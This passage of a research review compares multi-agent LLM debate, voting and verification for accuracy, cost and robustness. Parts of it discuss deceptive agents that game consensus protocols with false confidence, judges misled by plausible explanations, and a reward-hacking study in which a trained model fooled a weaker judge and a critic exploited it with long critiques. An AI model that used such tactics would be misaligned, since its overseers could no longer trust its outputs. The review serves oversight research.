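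*Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this ratio for four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 90 problems from AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition. In ordinary debate it was 0.85, so a right agent was more likely to abandon its answer than a wrong agent was to correct one. Agents still averaged 29.8 percent after the debate, compared with 23.1 percent for a single model, because most of their initial answers were wrong. This may also explain why Zhu and colleagues found that debate helped more on benchmarks where the model did badly.

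### What makes revision favour the truth

Agents in a debate need to differ, because a wrong agent can learn the right answer from a peer only if some peer has it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined agents that started wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone. Of these, 49.2 percent had no correct peer, and only 11.3 percent faced a majority of correct peers.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* explains a theorem by Hu and colleagues on when debate beats a vote. The theorem treats each response as evidence about a hidden concept behind the question. One of its conditions is that at least one first response fits the true concept better than any false one. Expected correctness in the next round is then higher than it would be without such a response. The theorem also assumes that agents update on what they read as a good statistician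 would, which real models often fail to do.

Confidence can help agents decide which peer to believe if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In Choi and colleagues' model, an agent with weights of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one keeps its 60 percent belief in the right answer after reading three right answers and two wrong ones. If each answer instead counts in proportion to its author's confidence, with 0.8 for right answers and 0.4 for wrong ones, the weights become 5.4 and 2.8, and belief rises to 66 percent. If the two confidence values are swapped, the weights become 4.2 and 3.6, and belief falls to 54 percent.

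Finally, good reasons have to be easier to check than bad ones are to invent. An agent can test the claim about the coat by multiplying. If two agents disagree about the year of an obscure treaty, neither can settle it by reading the other's explanation, and the more fluent one may win. According to *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, debate is likewise most defensible where agents can check answers or verify the claims behind them. In the paper's comparison, sharing full reasoning used 57 percent more tokens than having each agent reflect alone, but the accuracy of the majority vote was 77.35 percent in both cases.

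Bao and colleagues tried to make agents check each other's reasoning more closely. Before each revision, every agent wrote a separate comment on every other agent's reasoning, which could support it, correct it or ask a question. On AIME this raised the ratio of corrections to losses from 0.85 to 1.96 and average accuracy from 29.8 to 35.4 percent. An agent that alone had the right answer also persuaded a peer more often. But with four agents and four exchanges, the comments raise the number of calls from 20 to 68. Two controls used the same number of extra calls for general notes or self-criticism and reached 31.5 and 33.3 percent, so the directed comments seem to matter. The study does not include a plain vote over 68 samples, which would show whether the comments justify the extra calls.

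### Training agents to use diversity and confidence

Zhu and colleagues tested the first two conditions with five copies of a small model. To increase diversity, they sampled ten answers and started the debate from five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, changed the wording, and sometimes the language, more than the answer, and didn't have the same effect.

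The selection also discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of the ten samples agree and the other three each give a different answer, only two of the debate's five starting answers are the common one. The agents then have to identify that answer by judging the reasons for it, when a vote would have found it by counting.

Each agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to teach agents to give high scores when their answers were right and to use their peers' scores. During training, the agents began to ignore each other and write only a final answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". The reward makes agents mention their peers, but it can't guarantee that they consider what the peers wrote.

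The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks covering school mathematics, common sense, sentence completion, exam knowledge and science.

| Design | Calls | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 5 | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 25 | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from diverse answers | 30 | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 25 | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both changes | 30 | 76.0% | 70.8% |

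Ordinary debate scored below the vote, and most of the improvement only closes that gap. With both changes, debate beats the vote by about two points, but it makes six times as many calls and needs extra training. A vote over all ten starting samples would have been a fairer comparison. Training accounts for part of the gain, but probably not all of it. Agents that started from diverse answers and were trained only to choose the best one averaged 74.0 and 70.0 percent, below the versions that also learned to use confidence. The confidence-trained agents also beat the vote on both science benchmarks, which were not in the training data.

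Trained confidence offers no obvious protection against deception, since a deceptive member can give a false answer a confidence score of 10. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *Group Perspective Matters* that models often state high confidence in wrong answers, even after calibration.

### Free-MAD and other cheaper debates

In *Free-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) try to make debate more efficient and more robust. Their method needs only one round and doesn't aim for agreement. They warn each agent in the prompt that malicious peers may be spreading wrong answers. The agent must list its own steps, identify specific errors in the others' reasoning and check its own for the same errors. It must not adopt an answer just because the majority holds it, and it must keep its own answer if it can't tell whether the others are right.

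Free-MAD also replaces the final vote with a score over the whole debate. Each answer gets 20 points for every agent that gives it in round 0. In each later round k, an agent that keeps its answer adds 20/(k + 1) points to it, while an agent that changes its answer takes 25/(k + 1) points from the old one and adds 30/(k + 1) to the new one. A change adds more points because agents told not to conform are expected to change only for a good reason.

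Suppose that four of five agents first choose A and one chooses B, which gives A 80 points and B 20. In round 1, two agents move from A to B, so a vote over the latest answers favours B by three to two. Under Free-MAD, A loses 25 points for the two departures and gains 20 from the agents that stay, for a total of 75. B gains 30 from its new supporters and 10 from its old one, for a total of 60, so A wins. The first answers still count heavily, which protects a correct majority from harmful revisions but can also cancel good ones. The score doesn't depend on why an agent changes its answer. With three agents in the coat problem, the lone member's answer wins if one other agent switches to it, whether that answer is $75 or $80.

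Cui and colleagues compared Free-MAD with Du and colleagues' protocol and with versions of Free-MAD that had only one of its two changes. Most groups had four agents, drawn from a weak and a strong model, and most benchmarks had 80 questions.

| Prompt | Decision | Accuracy, one round | Accuracy, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Vote | 54.1% | 62.7% |
| Against conformity | Vote | 55.7% | 62.5% |
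| Ordinary | Score | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Against conformity | Score | 64.4% | 70.4% |

The two-round averages leave out the hardest competition problems, so the columns may not be directly comparable. Within each column, most of the gain comes from the score and little from the prompt. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties better, because groups of four often split two to two, and a vote must then pick at random or take the first answer. The prompt can also make agents invent objections. On an easy cipher whose solution was "encrypted word", an agent with the ordinary prompt answered correctly, while one with the new prompt argued its way to the wrong answer, "encrypted encrypted".

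Within each column, all four versions make the same number of calls. Four agents make 8 calls with one round and 12 with two, so dropping the second round cuts the number of calls by a third. Cui and colleagues counted only the tokens that agents wrote, so the token comparison is less complete. They also did not report a plain vote over eight samples, although they had noticed that a vote over the first answers sometimes beat the debate. The results therefore show that Free-MAD improves on ordinary debate at an equal number of calls, but not whether it beats voting at an equal budget.

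The robustness test, called a "communication attack", only stopped half the agents from receiving messages, while the others could still read everyone's answers. Ordinary debate lost up to 20 percent of its accuracy. Free-MAD lost little or even improved, since agents that receive no messages can't adopt their peers' mistakes. A plain vote would have lost nothing, because voters don't receive messages. The test included no false claims, so it provides no direct evidence about misleading input.

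Other designs save tokens by passing on fewer messages. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) keeps only a varied subset of them and gains an average of 1 to 3 percent over the next best method. However, it takes the better of two rounds for each debate, which can't be done reliably without the answer key.

Wu and colleagues trained two small controllers for debate, one to choose which peers each agent reads and one to adjust how randomly each agent samples. On four mathematical benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, the system averaged 72.3 percent accuracy with 10,900 tokens per question. A 16-sample vote reached 66.6 percent with 23,700 tokens, and ordinary debate reached 65.3 percent with 33,500. This is strong evidence that selective debate can be more accurate than a large vote while using fewer tokens. But the controllers learned from questions with known answers, while the vote used no such training data,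 and the token counts exclude training. The comparison also didn't include any deliberately misleading messages.

Skipping most debates uses the least compute. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, a lead agent answers alone, and a program checks the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. If these suggest uncertainty, one peer challenges the answer and another may offer support, and the lead agent revises its answer after each message. The system used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. However, when the lead agent gives a false answer with high confidence, the system skips the challenge that might have exposed the error.

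## The case for checking answers before using them

Voting selects the most common answer and debate favours the one that members find most convincing, but neither tests whether the answer is true. Supporters of verification therefore want someone to check each answer before the group relies on it. Chang and Chang (2026) argue in *TRACE*, a position paper without experiments, that agreement among samples from one model may reflect the model rather than the world, so one side should propose a claim and another should test it. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined 10,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 competition mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for 98 percent of the problems, but the majority answer was right for only about 43 percent, so a checker that recognised right answers would have more than doubled accuracy.

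Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. The same seems to be true for language models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models that solved 60 to 74 percent of a set of programming or logic problems alone judged proposed answers correctly 76 to 91 percent of the time. Part of the difference comes from chance, since a judge choosing between two verdicts can guess right half the time.

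### Exact checks and their gaps

Where the task allows it, a program is the most reliable checker. A proof checker tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, and a test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Neither needs a model call, and a persuasive explanation can't change the result of either check.

However, a test suite checks a program only on the inputs it contains. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, but failed a more thorough set. The rate was 1.5 percent for programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent for programs by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, those that were better at programming almost always had more false passes, as Stroebl and colleagues had already found in 2024. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly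 right and fail only on unusual inputs. All these models are old, so the exact rates may not hold today, but tests that were adequate for one model can be too weak for its successor.

### What a fallible verifier adds

Many tasks have no exact check, and a verifier model has to judge the answers. Suppose members propose answers one at a time and the group uses the first one that the verifier accepts. Let p be the share of proposals that are right, t the share of right proposals that pass, and f the share of wrong proposals that pass. Each try ends in acceptance with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, so the group needs 1/s tries on average. The share of accepted answers that are right is

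pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 60 percent of proposals are right, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 87 percent of accepted answers are right. It takes 1.6 tries on average to get an accepted answer. If the wrong answers come with persuasive explanations and the verifier accepts 70 percent of them, it accepts 28 wrong answers along with the 54 right ones. Then only 66 percent of accepted answers are right, and it takes 1.2 tries on average to get one accepted.

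The misled verifier raises the group's accuracy by just six points, from 60 percent without it to 66. But if each try takes one call to propose and one to check, the average number of calls falls from 3.2 to 2.4. Someone who watched only the number of calls and the acceptance rate would think the system had improved. An unexplained fall in the number of tries can be a sign that the verifier is accepting false answers.

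Allowing more tries can't make up for a lenient verifier. Iyengar proves that with at most N tries, the chance of ending with a right answer is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N. With the stricter verifier in the example, that chance is 82 percent when three tries are allowed, and it can't exceed 87 percent however many are allowed.

These figures assume that all questions are equally hard. Suppose that members are right 95 percent of the time on half the questions and 25 percent of the time on the other half, which still averages 60 percent. With the stricter verifier, overall accuracy is then 79 percent. Answers accepted on the first try are right 87 percent of the time, but those accepted on the fourth are right only 61 percent of the time, because nearly all the questions left by then are hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern when human experts rechecked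 accepted answers, with false passes more common on problems that had needed more attempts. So a low average number of tries can be a sign of a lenient verifier, and an answer accepted only after many tries is probably worth rechecking.

Verification can also lower accuracy when the group has no other proposal to use instead. In Iyengar's data on software-repair agents, a single attempt resolved 32.5 percent of the issues. Discarding every repair that a judge model rated less than 50 percent likely to be correct reduced this to 25.1 percent, because some of the discarded repairs were correct.

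### How often judge models accept convincing errors

A 70 percent pass rate for wrong answers is realistic for some tasks. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judge models on 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about images. The table gives the averages.

| What the judge saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
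|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Ordinary explanation | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

The persuasive arguments misled the judges no more than the ordinary explanations did. A faulty group member that clearly explains an honest mistake can therefore mislead the judges as much as a deceptive one. Judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added.

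The explanations mainly made the judges more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which understates the increase in wrong answers accepted. If 60 percent of proposals are right, applying the formula above to the table's first two rows shows that accepted answers are right 67 percent of the time without explanations and 65 percent with them, after an average of 1.45 and 1.24 tries. The loss in correctness is small because these judges were poor even without explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of questions.

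Judges of text can be lenient too. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65 percent of the errors by the three best small judge models were acceptances of wrong answers. The judge model in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) erred toward strictness on legal questions. It accepted about 3 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 15 percent of the right ones, some of them for leaving out details. The direction of the error depends on the judge and the task, so users need to measure it before relying on the verdicts.

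Adding judges removes only errors that the judges don't share. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes rechecking one answer from drawing new answers, and notes that a learned judge's repeated agreement doesn't show that the judge is sound. Iyengar shows that when judges decide by majority vote and proposals on a given question are unlimited, extra judges make accepted answers more reliable if and only if they raise the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

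Iyengar tested this with eight judge models, drawing one at random for each verdict. On competition mathematics, using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for right answers and from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for wrong ones. The second increase is proportionally larger, and the extra verdicts brought practically no gain. The judges shared too many errors for a majority to help, since a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On graduate-level science questions, using nine verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of proposals.

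*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judge models shared errors on a health benchmark, much as Kohli's voters did. Three judges repeated another judge's errors in 55.8 percent of their verdicts, compared with an expected 27.5 percent if their errors were independent. Replacing a panel of voters with a panel of judges therefore doesn't by itself make the errors independent.

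A verifier also depends on the evidence it receives. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), verifiers read output from a software tool and judged a fixed false answer. For three kinds of false claim, they accepted the answer 30 times out of 30 when the output was misleadingly worded and never when it was clearly worded. In selected cases, false acceptance disappeared when the researchers gave the verifiers the underlying facts and also changed the question they had to answer, but neither change was enough alone.

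### Letting every member check its neighbours

If a group relies on one verifier, deceiving that verifier is enough to deceive the group. Lee and colleagues spread the job over all members in a protocol called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent first answers alone and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be right. Every round then has three steps after the agents have exchanged answers:

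1. **Score.** Each agent works through the problem itself and scores every answer it has received. It ignores any confidence that the sender claims.
2. **Filter.** The agent looks at the answers that it scored below its own and discards the lowest of them, up to a fixed number F.
3. **Refine.** The agent reads the remaining answers with their scores, and either revises its answer or keeps it.

Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its three neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If F is 1, it discards only the answer scored 0.2. If F is 3, it discards the answers scored 0.6 and 0.2 but keeps the one scored 0.9, which it rates above its own.

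The protocol's guarantee assumes that no reliable agent has more than F faulty or deceptive neighbours. Suppose a bad neighbour's answer survives after a reliable agent has discarded F others. At most F − 1 of the discarded answers came from bad neighbours, so at least one came from a reliable neighbour, and the surviving answer scored at least as high as that one. If the agent discarded fewer than F answers, it removed every answer that scored below its own. Either way, no surviving answer scores lower than the worst-scored answer from a reliable agent. The guarantee covers only scores, though, and an agent that misjudges the problem can give a false answer a high score.

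Filtering also creates a risk that agents will discard the only messages connecting two parts of the group. Lee and colleagues therefore require an (F+1)-robust network. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping subgroups, at least one has a member with r or more neighbours outside that subgroup.

With F = 1, the network has to be 2-robust. Suppose four agents are linked in a ring, in the order A, B, C, D, and split into two groups, A with B and C with D. Each agent has only one neighbour in the other group. If each discards that neighbour's answer, the groups never influence each other and can settle on different answers. Adding a link between A and C makes the network 2-robust. A then has two neighbours in the other group, C and D, and can discard only one of their answers. However the four agents are split into two groups, some agent has two neighbours in the other group. Protecting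 against more bad neighbours requires more links, and each link adds text for agents to read.

#### Tests against a method that trusts reported confidence

Lee and colleagues compared their protocol with CP-WBFT, a method by Zheng and colleagues that favours answers whose senders report high confidence. Each group had four strong members, two weak ones and one deceptive one, and F was set to 3. The deceptive member sent answers to unrelated questions and claimed complete confidence in them. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven members before and after six rounds in which every member could read every other member.

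| Questions | Self-Anchored Consensus | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | 69.5% → 69.5% | 69.0% → 14.3% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 53.7% → 54.1% | 52.7% → 42.3% |
| 500 mathematics problems, smaller models | 55.7% → 62.1% | 56.6% → 45.5% |

The results show the danger of trusting a number that a deceptive member can choose freely. The commonsense test is small, with each question worth more than three percentage points, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance, and the larger test shows a gap in the same direction.

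The results are weaker evidence that the protocol withstands skilled deception. An answer to an unrelated question is easy to reject, and the deceptive member never argued for a plausible falsehood like those that misled the judges in Cai and colleagues' study. An overconfident agent can also give right answers low scores and keep its own wrong answer. The group has to choose F without knowing how many members are bad, and even a fully connected network of seven agents is only 4-robust, so F can't exceed 3.

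Another test by Lee and colleagues shows that communication can still lower accuracy. Four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three deceptive ones answered problems from HMMT, a difficult mathematics competition. The honest agents all started with the right answer on every problem. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, their accuracy was 93 percent, compared with 10 percent under CP-WBFT. A plain vote over the first answers would have been right every time, since four of the seven votes were always correct. It would have taken 7 calls, while Self-Anchored Consensus takes 91.

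### Trust built on past answers

Scoring each message separately wastes what the group could learn about its members over time. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score that changes after each question. A judge rates the group's final answer with a reward r between −1 and 1, and the system estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The new score is

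old score × (1 + η × contribution × r),

where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose η is 0.5 and an agent with a score of 0.5 made a contribution of 0.6. Its score rises to 0.65 if the group's answer earned the full reward and falls to 0.35 if it earned the full penalty. On later questions, agents with higher scores have more influence on the group's answer.

Credibility scoring can work even when most members are deceptive, unlike a plain vote. In groups with three deceptive members and two honest ones, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 agents on school mathematics from 65 to 75.5 percent. Llama 3.2 agents connected in a chain gained 20 points, reaching 43 percent. Performance fell in one setting, where Mistral agents in a chain lost 7 points on open-ended research questions.

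The honest minority prevailed with help from an outside judge, GPT-4o mini, which assessed the final answers and was a stronger model than any of the agents. The method therefore relies on trusting the judge instead of the agents. If the judge accepts convincing errors, the agents that produce them will earn higher scores. A history of good answers also doesn't guarantee that the next one will be good, since a deceptive agent could behave well until its score is high.

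DecentLLMs, which Jo and Park (2025) describe in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, uses several evaluators and limits the influence of each one. Worker agents answer independently, as in a vote, and the evaluators, which are separate agents, score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system combines the evaluators' scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and selects the answer with the highest combined score.

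With a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If four honest evaluators give an answer 15, 16, 17 and 18 points and a deceptive one gives it 0, the average drops to 13.2 but the median is 16. The method requires honest majorities among both workers and evaluators, whereas credibility scoring can tolerate a deceptive majority of agents if its judge is sound. The median also doesn't protect against a mistake that most of the honest evaluators share.

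### A judge who hears both sides

A judge may miss an error because nobody points it out. As a remedy, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human or a weaker model decide which is right. Unlike the debaters in the previous section, these two don't have to agree and don't vote.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge may need to read very little. Suppose Alice claims a result for a calculation with 1,048,576 elementary steps. She writes down the result of every step, and Bob either accepts the calculation or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. If Alice's result is false, at least one step must be wrong, so Bob can win by pointing to it. If every step is right, the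 judge will find no error wherever Bob points. In general, a calculation with m steps requires the judge to read about log₂(m) + 3 bits.

This proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error. Doubly efficient debate, a theory from 2023, relaxes this assumption with protocols in which an honest debater can win using a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with far more computing power.

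A dishonest debater may also build a long argument whose flaw nobody can find. Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, addresses these obfuscated arguments. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability. The debate then continues on an estimate that the prover disputes. The estimator doesn't have to find the hidden flaw as long as its probabilities are sound. The method is guaranteed to work only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

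#### What happened with real judges

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in 2023 and 2024, human and model judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues caution that some of the gains came when debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, so debate may have helped by supplying evidence. They add that forcing the adviser to defend an answer it might not believe also favored debate in the comparison.

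Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem gave the verdict. Adding the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as it did without the critic.

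Two conditions separated the successful pairs from the others. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In one unsuccessful pair, the share of correct verdicts that the judge reached by checking fell from 82 percent without a critic to 31 percent with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a designer can measure both conditions before using the system. The critic's first message produced almost all of the gain. Further rebuttals added computation and hardly changed any verdicts.

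Human judges may benefit from debate more reliably than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is still modest for a choice between two statements. A single adviser did not improve accuracy. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

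A less adversarial format may suit the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 percent but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. The conflict seems to have given the stronger judges useful information that the joint account left out.

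A critic may matter most when a model has many chances to learn to fool its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding answers that a weaker judge accepted. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the model to criticize its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 without it, and 77.3 when the reward came from the answer key. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, it won almost every exchange by writing very long critiques, so the researchers had to limit them to 150 words.

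## Whether discussion improves accuracy at equal cost

Supporters of debate usually compare it with a single answer, and it often does well. Critics object that a debate makes many more model calls, and that using those calls for extra votes or for a second try by each agent alone might help as much. The comparison with a single answer shows whether the whole procedure helps. Testing whether reading other agents' messages helps requires a control that makes the same number of calls but doesn't let agents see each other's messages.

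*The Cost of Consensus* made both comparisons with groups of ten copies of a small model. In the debates, each agent revised its answer twice, each time after reading the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasons. In the control, each agent also revised twice but read only its own previous answer. Both designs used 30 calls per question and ended with a vote. The questions were school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and exam questions from five difficult subjects (MMLU-Hard).

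| Questions | Model | One answer | Debate | Revising alone | Debate's tokens, relative to revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 3.4 times |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 2.2 times |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 3.3 times |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 2.8 times |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 2.2 times |
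| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 2.7 times |

Debate beats a single answer in four of the six cases and never beats revising alone, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Whether debate appears to help can depend on the baseline. In the first row, its accuracy is more than double that of a single answer but two points lower than that of revising alone.

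In another control, agents saw their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, and they scored higher than agents in debate in five of the six cases. The unrelated reasoning may have supplied useful arithmetic or formatting, but it can't have contained the answer to the problem at hand, so most of debate's gain over a single answer probably came from the chance to try again.

The same study shows a limit of the c/h condition from the case for debate. A favourable ratio means that a debate improves on its own first answers, but agents can improve more by revising alone. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's debaters corrected 18.8 percent of wrong answers and abandoned 6.9 percent of right ones. That ratio of 2.7 is high enough to raise accuracy as long as fewer than 73 percent of the agents are right, yet revising alone did better.

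### Reconsidering with and without peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates the effects of voting, reconsidering, seeing peers' answers and seeing their reasoning. Five GPT-4o agents independently answered 4,900 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, then reconsidered only the 1,048 on which they disagreed. Each agent reconsidered its first answer under three separate conditions: with no information about its peers, with their answers only, and with their answers and reasoning.

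| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone, then a vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers, then a vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing peers' answers and reasoning, then a vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Reconsidering with peers' full reasoning and reconsidering alone tied, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 points either way, so the test rules out a large benefit from peers' reasoning here but not a small one. The 57 percent difference in tokens understates the relative increase from reading that reasoning, because both totals include the 3,500 tokens of the first vote. The second stage added 969 tokens per question without peers and 3,519 with their reasoning, 3.6 times as many.

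Reading their peers' reasoning did help individual agents. On the disputed questions, their average accuracy was 36.9 percent at first, 42.2 percent after reconsidering alone and 45.9 percent after reading the reasoning. But an extra right answer changes the group's result only if it changes which answer has the most votes. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the full reasoning corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others.

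The comparison doesn't include a ten-answer vote, which would have taken about as much computation as the full debate. The extra answers might not have improved accuracy much, since the agents ran at the setting that gives the least random variation, and going from one answer to five raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. The result also comes from a single round of debate among copies of one model.

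### Room to read and room to reason

*Think More or Read More?* calculates how much room for reasoning peers' messages take away. In a window of W tokens, a debater has to fit the question (q tokens), some fixed overhead (c) and a message of m tokens from each of the other n − 1 agents. Its remaining room for reasoning is

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m.

A voter reads no messages, so it keeps W − q − c. The expected accuracy of one agent with g tokens of room is

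p × g^κ / (g^κ + h^κ),

where p is its accuracy with unlimited room, h is the room at which it reaches half of that accuracy, and κ sets how sharply accuracy rises around h. The researchers estimated these values by cutting off a single agent's reasoning at different lengths. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, p is 87.4 percent, h is 256 tokens and κ is 6.9. The table applies the formulas to a window of 2,000 tokens, with 128 for the question, 64 for overhead and 320 for each message.

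| Agents | Debater's room | Debater's accuracy | Voter's room | Voter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,168 | 87% | 1,808 | 87% |
| 5 | 528 | 87% | 1,808 | 87% |
| 6 | 208 | 17% | 1,808 | 87% |

Most of this model's solutions take more than 208 tokens, so the sixth agent's message leaves too little room to finish one. The table doesn't account for anything that debaters learn from each other. With five agents, raising p by about 0.6 points would make a debater as accurate as a voter, but with six, a debater would still be less accurate even if its accuracy with unlimited room were perfect.

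The researchers compared voting with one round of debate at 980 combinations of model, task, context window and group size. Voting did at least as well in 93 percent of them. In a statistical test, voting was clearly better in 57 percent of the combinations and debate in 0.5 percent, with no clear difference in the rest. Voting's advantage depends on the window, and for Qwen on school mathematics it fell below one point at around 6,000 tokens. Many current models have much longer windows, so this theory gives little reason to expect voting to be more accurate on short questions, though it still takes less compute. The window limit matters more when the agents share long documents or write long solutions.

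### Full debate against sparser designs

Bertalanic and Fortuna (2026), who also worked on *The Cost of Consensus*, later tested a wider range of designs in *An Exact Generate-Transform Decomposition of Small-LLM Team Scaling Across Orchestration Architectures*. They compared eight sparse designs, in which most agents read few or no messages and a manager model writes the final answer. In the Star design, 29 workers answer alone and the manager reads their reports. In Proposer-Critic, about half the agents propose answers and each of the others criticises one proposal. In a Chain, agents revise one answer in turn.

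The experiment also included a full debate, in which 30 agents each read the other 29 agents' responses over two rounds, and a control in which the 30 agents revised their responses alone. The table shows averages over 15 cases, with five small models each tested on three hard benchmarks.

| Design | Calls | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 38.6% |
| Proposer-Critic | 30 | 45.2% |
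| Best sparse design in each case | 30 | 47.4% |
| Full debate | 90 | 46.8% |
| Revising alone | 90 | 47.5% |

The best sparse design beat full debate in 10 of the 15 cases and used 7 to 24 times fewer tokens, but Bertalanic and Fortuna picked that design for each case after seeing the results. Proposer-Critic, the best single sparse design on average, did slightly worse than full debate across all the cases. Revising alone, which requires no choice of design, was 0.7 points more accurate than debate on average, while debate used 2.5 to 6.7 times as many tokens.

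A single agent may be a better use of tokens than any of these groups. When the researchers asked one agent to check its work at length and let it write up to ten times as much, its accuracy rose by 9.2 points on the 14 cases, and its token use rose from 528 to 1,995 per question. No sparse design was as accurate on average over the same questions. Comparing debate only with a short single answer can therefore make debate look better than it is.

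Debate did better on programming tasks. With 30 agents, it beat revising alone by 2.4 points, and the difference was positive for all five models. This may be because a program is easier to check than a claim about a scientific fact. But a one-round debate that used 60 calls only roughly tied the best sparse design, which used 30.

#### Finding a right answer and keeping it

Bertalanic and Fortuna explain the results by splitting accuracy into two parts:

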